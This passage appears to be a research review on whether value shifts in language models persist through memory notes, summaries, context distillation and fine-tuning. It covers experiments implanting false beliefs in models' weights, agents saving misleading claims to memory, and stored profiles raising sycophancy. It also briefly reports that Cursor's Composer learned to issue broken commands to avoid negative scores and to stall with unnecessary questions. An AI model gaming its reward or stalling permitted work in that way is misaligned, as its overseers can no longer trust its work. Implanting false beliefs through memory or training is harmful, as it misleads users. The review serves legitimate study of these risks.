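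Memory settings affect any test for carry-over in a consumer application. A temporary chat in ChatGPT never creates memories, but it may use existing ones unless the user selects the "Unpersonalized" option. Anthropic says users can turn off Claude's memory for a single chat.

### What repeated summaries remove

The model that writes a summary has to predict what the agent will need later. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that this prediction may be wrong and that the mistake cannot be detected from the summary alone. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents whose summaries heavily compress even the latest context.

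*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured how many project decisions survive repeated summarising. The test conversations contained 20 decisions that differed from the usual choice, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12. A model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and a model summarised the result again. After one round 91 per cent of the decisions were intact, after two 62 per cent, and after three 46 per cent. In an example from the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a week's conversation of 350 turns goes through at least three rounds.

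When a decision disappeared, the project tended to return to the ordinary choice. This is a reset, and a position that had been argued for could disappear the same way. *Facts as First Class Objects* proposes a rival way to store facts, which kept all 20 decisions, so it would be useful for someone without a competing method to repeat the test.

A summary could also separate an argument from a reason to distrust it. Suppose each has a 46 per cent chance of surviving three rounds of summarising, independently of the other. Both would survive in 21 per cent of conversations, only the argument in 25 per cent, only the reason to distrust it in 25 per cent, and neither in 29 per cent. A real summariser might keep or drop them together, which would make separation rarer.

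Saving the full transcript may not make up for what a summary leaves out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that no method consistently beat letting the model summarise its own work, even when the software also wrote the earlier context to a file. If the summary doesn't show that something is missing, the agent may have no reason to open the file.

### A user's moral view stored as a memory

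Published tests of whether a model's own shifted value carries over through compaction or a saved note are hard to find. Bensal and colleagues come closest, but the moral view in their experiment is the user's. They took 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree and had a model invent a norm for each that could lead someone to endorse the immoral action. Two models then simulated a short conversation between an assistant and a user who held the norm.

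Another model then answered the dilemma in one of three conditions: with no other text, after the full conversation, or after the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. Bensal and colleagues counted how often an answer that was right with no other text switched to the immoral option. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Text before the dilemma | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| None (asked again) | 1.0% |
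| Full conversation | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% |

Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, yet these had about seven times the effect of the full conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6 per cent of cases after the full conversation and in 40.2 per cent with Mem0.

Much of the difference came from the loss of the assistant's replies. Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's norm (43.7 per cent) or criticised it (42.1 per cent). Zep kept more of the assistant's replies, and its rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent when the assistant had criticised the norm. When the user had accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 per cent because the retraction was in the user's own turns.

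The amount of text mattered less than what it included. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted memories with a prose summary of both sides, the rate fell from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent, although the summary was about as compressed as ordinary memories. The prompt that introduced the text also had an effect. In a separate comparison, models switched in 12.6 per cent of cases when they received the conversation with a minimal prompt and in 21.4 per cent when it came with the prompt normally used for memories.

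The conversations were simulated, and annotators found some of them only partly realistic. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a change in the model carries over, because the model rarely changed its answer after the full conversation.

### Claims that agents saved for themselves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether false claims could pass into later sessions through an agent's own notes. Their OpenClaw agents saw misleading claims during background activity, did other tasks, and then received one of several requests to save what they had learned. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agent a task where the claim was relevant. The table shows how often the agent saved the claim and how often it acted on it in the new session.

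| User's request to save | Claim saved | Later session influenced | Influenced when web search was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Request that named the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per condition. At the highest level, 41 agents saved the claim and 34 of them later acted on it. When agents were not asked to save anything, they wrote nothing to the memory file and the new session was unaffected, consistent with the reset argument. When the misleading item was one of 20, the highest rates fell to 28.9 per cent for saving the claim and 17.8 per cent for later acting on it.

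All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which its developers have since changed. The false claims concerned software versions, financial products and academic references, so any conclusion about values is an inference. Values might be easier to shift, because web search reduced the influence of the false claims, and a model can't look up whether zoos are wrong in the same way. But training may have given the model firm moral positions, which could be harder to shift than its beliefs about invented financial products it had no prior knowledge of.

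### Lost sources and the sleeper effect

Zhang and colleagues call it "source laundering" when an outside claim enters an agent's memory without its source and later reappears as the agent's own knowledge. They compare this to the sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence as a reason to distrust it loses force. In both cases, the content lasts longer than the information about where it came from.

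The OpenClaw results are only a loose match, because the experiment did not include a discounting cue that was later left out of the notes. Influence did rise in one comparison. Agents acted on the claims in about 47 per cent of runs on average when they were given the task immediately, in the same session and without web search. In a new session, the rate was 75.6 per cent after the most explicit request to save, but only 42.2 per cent after a direct instruction. The two experiments also followed different procedures, so this is weak evidence of a delayed rise.

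Bensal and colleagues' moral dilemmas are a closer match. The assistant's criticism works somewhat like a discounting cue, which gives people a reason to doubt a message, and Mem0's extraction mostly removed it. When the assistant was critical, 5.3 per cent of answers switched after the full conversation, compared with 42.1 per cent with Mem0.

However, losing the criticism explains only part of the rise. Compared with a supportive assistant, criticism lowered the rate by 10 points in the full conversation but by less than 2 points with Mem0. The rate after a supportive assistant, where there was no criticism to lose, also rose, from 15.5 to 43.7 per cent. The stored norm was more persuasive than it had been in the full conversation, perhaps because it was short, appeared next to the question and came with instructions for using memories.

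An agent can't recover the source of a message from a note that omits it, whereas a person who has only stopped connecting the message with its source can still remember the source. Software that also stores a link to the original conversation could restore the source for the agent.

### Whether stored profiles make models more agreeable

A stored profile can change a model's moral verdicts even when nobody has argued for a position. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

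The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a profile that a model had written from those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
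| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, as in Bensal and colleagues' experiment. Jain and colleagues paired the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they think the instruction may have mattered more than the information in it. They built the profiles themselves because the programming interface gave them no access to the memory features of commercial assistants.

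This part of the study measured the model's judgment of the user's behaviour. In another part, students rated how closely a model's explanations of political topics matched their views. The match improved only when the model could infer those views accurately from the conversations.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested the effect of stored beliefs more directly. The models were sycophantic in about 93 per cent of tests on ideological topics, often by endorsing a belief in the user's stored memories. Disabling the memories reduced the rate substantially.

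### Keeping track of what a user believes

Users change their minds too, and a memory system may keep supplying an opinion they have abandoned. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested whether models can follow such changes, using 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions on health, politics, personal values and products. Human annotators scored the user's beliefs after each session, and seven models tried to estimate the same scores. This measures how accurately a model describes the user's beliefs, so a model could do well without having a stable position of its own.

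Giving the models the five most relevant earlier sessions raised their average score for tracking revised beliefs by 0.09, out of a maximum of 1. Retrieval can therefore help a model track a change in a user's view instead of just restoring the old one.

Myakala and colleagues also conclude that models nudge users towards different beliefs, but their experiment can't show this because the tested models took no part in the conversations, which were written in advance. The score for resisting drift is also doubtful. Its formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual belief, in sessions where that belief is supposed to stay the same. If the belief does stay the same, the product is zero and every model gets a perfect score, so the published scores of 0.57 to 0.81 are hard to interpret.

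### Persistence or renewed persuasion

Suppose ChatGPT saves a note about the zoo argument and the model opposes zoos again the next day. To the user, the shift has persisted. But the note is the model's only trace of the conversation, so it would have the same effect on a model that had never had the argument.

A researcher could check this by copying the note into an account with no history. The ratings below are invented, and the baseline is again 30.

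| Text before the zoo question in a new conversation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Saved note: the user thinks zoos are wrong | 42 |
| The same note, copied into an account that never had the argument | 42 |
| Note: the assistant came to agree that zoos are wrong | 55 |
| The same note, with the best objection to it | 38 |

If ratings differed between the two accounts with the same note, something else, such as a second note, would have to be carrying over. The last two rows test whether a record of the model's own agreement influences it and whether a summary of both sides weakens that influence.

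Bensal and colleagues' results support the idea that stored text persuades the model again. GPT-5.2 switched 4.7 points more often after the full conversation than with no other text, and 40.2 points more often with Mem0's memories. The first increase was less than an eighth of the second, so most of the persuasion happened when the model received the memories.

A model's context window limits what can influence a single reply, but not how long that influence can last. Software can supply a 47-token note, which takes up less than 0.005 per cent of a one-million-token window, at the start of every conversation for years. Since each conversation starts with few other turns to dilute the note, its effect need not decay from one session to the next.

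A saved note may persuade the model again in each session without the shift persisting in the model itself. In that case, the note remains if the company replaces the model, and the new model may respond to it more or less strongly than the old one did. Removing the note should remove its effect, but the user may have to delete the same information elsewhere too. OpenAI advises users to delete both a saved memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, and to check other places where it appears.

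A note could also lead to more notes that reinforce it. If a note leads the model to oppose zoos in a second conversation, the software may save that answer too, and deleting the first note would then no longer restore the baseline. Researchers could test this by letting an assistant store memories over several sessions, deleting only the original note, and probing the model again.

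## When a shift is trained into the weights

If a developer adjusts a model's weights until the model opposes zoos, it will oppose them in a fresh context too. Deleting a saved note should end its influence, but training leaves no text to delete. The reset argument therefore applies only to conversations with the same version of a model.

### Training on conversations

The most direct way to train a model on conversations is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the weights to make a given reply more probable after a given message.

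The effect of training on a transcript of the zoo argument is less clear. The model concedes after ten rounds of argument, so training on the transcript makes a concession more probable after an argument of that kind. It may or may not also shift the baseline.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on invented documents that treated false claims as true, and put each claim in the system prompt above its document. When training changed the weights in small steps, the model accepted the claims only if the prompt contained them. When the steps were two or four times as large, it accepted them even when the prompt didn't contain them.

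Developers also choose which words to train on, and they usually train only on the model's replies, with the user's messages as context. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that, with invented chats asserting false claims, this implanted the claims less well than training on both sides of the chat. A user's arguments may therefore influence the next model mainly through the current model's replies.

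### Context distillation

A developer can also train a model to answer as if it had read a text that it no longer receives. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed this method, called context distillation, partly because a long prompt takes up space in the context window and computing time in every request. It has five steps:

1. The developer chooses the context that the model should absorb, such as a set of instructions.
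2. Two copies of the same model serve as teacher and student.
3. Both copies receive the same question, but only the teacher receives the context.
4. Software measures how far the student's probabilities for the reply differ from the teacher's.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference, and the process repeats with many other questions.

The measure in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In the form given in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), training minimises this quantity, where *c* is the context:

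average over questions *x* of KL( teacher's p(*y* | *c*, *x*) ‖ student's p(*y* | *x*) )

In an earlier example, a model chose "zoos are wrong" in 30 per cent of fresh contexts and in 70 per cent of cases after a persuasive argument. If that argument is the context, the teacher starts at 70 per cent and the student at 30. With two possible answers, the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.34

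The training loss falls to 0.08 when the student reaches 50 per cent and to zero at 70 per cent. If the student overshoots to 90 per cent, the loss rises to 0.15. Training therefore pushes the student towards 70 per cent, and the teacher's shift becomes the student's baseline.

Newer versions reverse the comparison, so the student learns from replies it would actually write. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes a reply without the context, and training compares its probabilities at each token with those of a teacher that has the context. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same method but counts only the 256 most probable tokens at each position to save computation.

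Researchers have used context distillation to train values and character as well as skills. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the first work of this kind distilled a fixed context, such as a persona or a constitution (a statement of principles for the model). The 2021 paper suggested that repeated distillation might resemble "loading the model with a long-term memory or pseudo-identity". No published experiment seems to have used a persuasive conversation as the context, but the method would work in the same way. The result would depend on the questions in step 3, so a student trained only on questions about zoos might not adopt the teacher's new view of leather.

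### Prompted and trained beliefs under questioning

Slocum and colleagues compared false beliefs from a prompt with false beliefs from training. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from the plausible (that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025) to the absurd (that gravity follows an inverse cube law).

For the prompted version, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For the trained version, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A third method, which edits the weights directly, performed poorly throughout.

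| Test | Belief from a prompt | Belief from training |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks, such as writing code that depends on the claim | Usually used | Usually used |
| Instruction to ignore what it was taught and use common sense | Fell substantially | Fell slightly |
| Four-turn debate with a model arguing against the claim | Often abandoned | Mostly kept |

The trained beliefs were weaker when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

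A claim about Kansas, where voters rejected an abortion amendment in 2022, shows the difference between the two methods. Both versions of the model answered that the amendment had passed. The researchers then told each version that another model with false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the trained model repeated that it had passed.

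Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Ordinary classifiers labeled false claims as true, whether the claims came from prompting or training. Stricter classifiers, trained on implanted facts in a smaller model, detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible trained ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended.

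The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained to believe certain claims, up to 1,200 tokens to think critically before it answered, and its belief in those claims did not consistently fall.

Slocum and colleagues tested a prompt that comes closer to a long argument. They put 20 earlier exchanges in the context, and in eight of them the model had already asserted the false claim. This produced a stronger belief than describing the claim in the system prompt, but training on documents still worked better. The comparison is also unequal in length, because the documents came to about 20 million tokens and a prompt is far shorter. The false beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

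It is uncertain whether values would behave like these facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs. Training worked better for false claims that the original model rated as more probable, and this rating explained about 60 per cent of the variation on most measures. If the same holds for values, a model that is divided about zoos would be easier to retrain than one with a firm position.

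How a conversation frames a position may also affect what a model learns from training on it. Warnings that the documents were false had little effect except on the absurd claims. But when the researchers trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend a claim was true, the model did not believe the claim once they removed the instruction. Training on a transcript of an apparently sincere change of mind might therefore shift a model's baseline where training on role-play would not.

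Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment combines the two methods. They trained a model to accept any claim that appeared in a marked part of its prompt, rather than implanting particular claims. They counted only replies that acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. For claims not seen in training, the rate of such replies rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. The original model often went along with a claim but said where it came from, so part of the increase is a change in how the model talked about claims.

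In another test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that reliable sources contradicted its claim. The retrained model kept the claim more often than the original, but less often than models trained on that specific claim. So training can change how strongly later context influences a model, even if its baseline stays the same.

### Which stage of training sets stated values

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour whichever of two replies people or another model preferred. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked stated values through both stages in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They saved copies of the models at intervals during training, and each copy gave five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified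 each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances, often very early in training. Within the first 9 per cent of its training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, one Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of invented instructions and replies, neutral answers rose by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15.

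The models had picked up the stances in the data. In WildChat, 72.3 per cent of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67 per cent were supportive. Developers typically use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so a model can acquire political stances from data that nobody chose for its political content.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference algorithms, PPO, DPO and SIMPO, using UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference pairs. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer, in percentage points.

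| Topic | PPO | DPO | SIMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The paper describes the changes at this stage as minimal, which understates some of them. A rise of 27 points is not far below the 38 points from supervised fine-tuning. DPO's small figure for immigration also does not show a 12-point fall in neutral answers. Most of the lost neutral answers became opposed.

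In most UltraFeedback pairs, the preferred and rejected replies differ more in style than in values. To see whether this explained the small changes, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive replies were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SIMPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises departures from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. When the opposing replies were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

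### Whether trained changes survive more training

The stances a model learned in supervised fine-tuning largely survived later training on pairs of responses that did not differ in values, but shifted when the pairs did differ. A value trained into the weights is therefore more durable than a shift within a conversation, though further training can still change it.

Later training can also unintentionally erase earlier learning. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a Google experiment in which models learned to translate one new language after another. With standard fine-tuning, they forgot earlier languages as they learned later ones. A value learned in training might fade in the same way, although a stance on zoos is much less to retain than a language.

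The design of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) would suit a test of whether a trained shift in values persists. A model learns 20 facts in sequence, and after each update the researchers check whether it can still use all the earlier ones. The test could use moral positions instead of facts, with later updates on unrelated subjects playing the role of filler turns in a conversation.

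### Whether models learn from individual conversations

As of late November 2026, there is no good evidence that any widely used chat model updates its weights from individual conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes Claude and GPT models as learning nothing from users while deployed. Their developers may collect feedback, but they train and test a new version separately before releasing it. S&P Global (2026) reported that most deployed systems do not update their weights during use.

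Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist. Even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

The closest exception is Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. For Composer, its coding agent, the same cycle takes five hours. The company prefers real users to simulated ones because simulated ones introduce errors. It says most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' judgments and release a new model every few months.

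Cursor's models learn from pooled reactions to code, so a programmer who argues with Composer about zoos is unlikely to affect anyone else's answers. But according to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, the training has taught Composer unwanted behaviour, such as issuing broken commands to avoid negative scores and putting off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Frequent updates don't necessarily mean that a model is learning from its conversations. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that Elon Musk asked users for feedback on xAI's Grok and confirmed weekly upgrades, but it doesn't show what data xAI trained the upgrades on. The start-up Trajectory makes custom models for companies by automatically retraining open models on each customer's usage data. Inc. Russia lists the legal AI company Harvey among Trajectory's clients.

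Research is moving towards models that learn as people use them. In October 2026, Google researchers published a "sleep" method, in which a model periodically stops taking input and transfers what it learned in use to its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal treats this as research that Google may or may not put into a product. In a November preprint covered in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an open model edited its own weights to improve at maths, but each session started from the original weights. If a chatbot used a method like Google's on its conversations, starting a new chat might no longer return it to its old baseline.

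### From many conversations to the next model

A user who changes a model's answer in one conversation has almost no influence on the next model, even if the developer trains on that conversation. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 exchanges about zoos, and the next model learns the average of the ratings in them. If one exchange contains a rating of 65 and the rest contain 30, the baseline rises by 0.0035 points, compared with 14 points if 4,000 exchanges contain a rating of 65. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the ratings of 65 follow an argument and the new model might learn to give that rating only after an argument.

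Developers may give some conversations more weight than others, which could increase the effect. If users rate a model more highly when it concedes, and the developer trains on those ratings, the preferred and rejected replies will express different values. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs can change a model's stances considerably.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the large developers train on user conversations. The commentator Goedecke guesses that OpenAI trains GPT-5 continuously in the background, partly on output from ChatGPT.

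No published study appears to show that persuasion in conversations changed the values of a later model. The WildChat result comes closest, since real conversations did set the stances of the models trained on them. However, those models acquired a tendency towards neutral answers, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5's own style. The tendency does not seem to have come from the users' opinions.

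Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one model on a large set of conversations, some of which contain successful persuasion, and several more copies on the same set with those conversations removed. They would then ask every copy about zoos in fresh contexts. Only a developer could do this with the records of a commercial chatbot, but an academic group could run a smaller version with an open model and simulated users.
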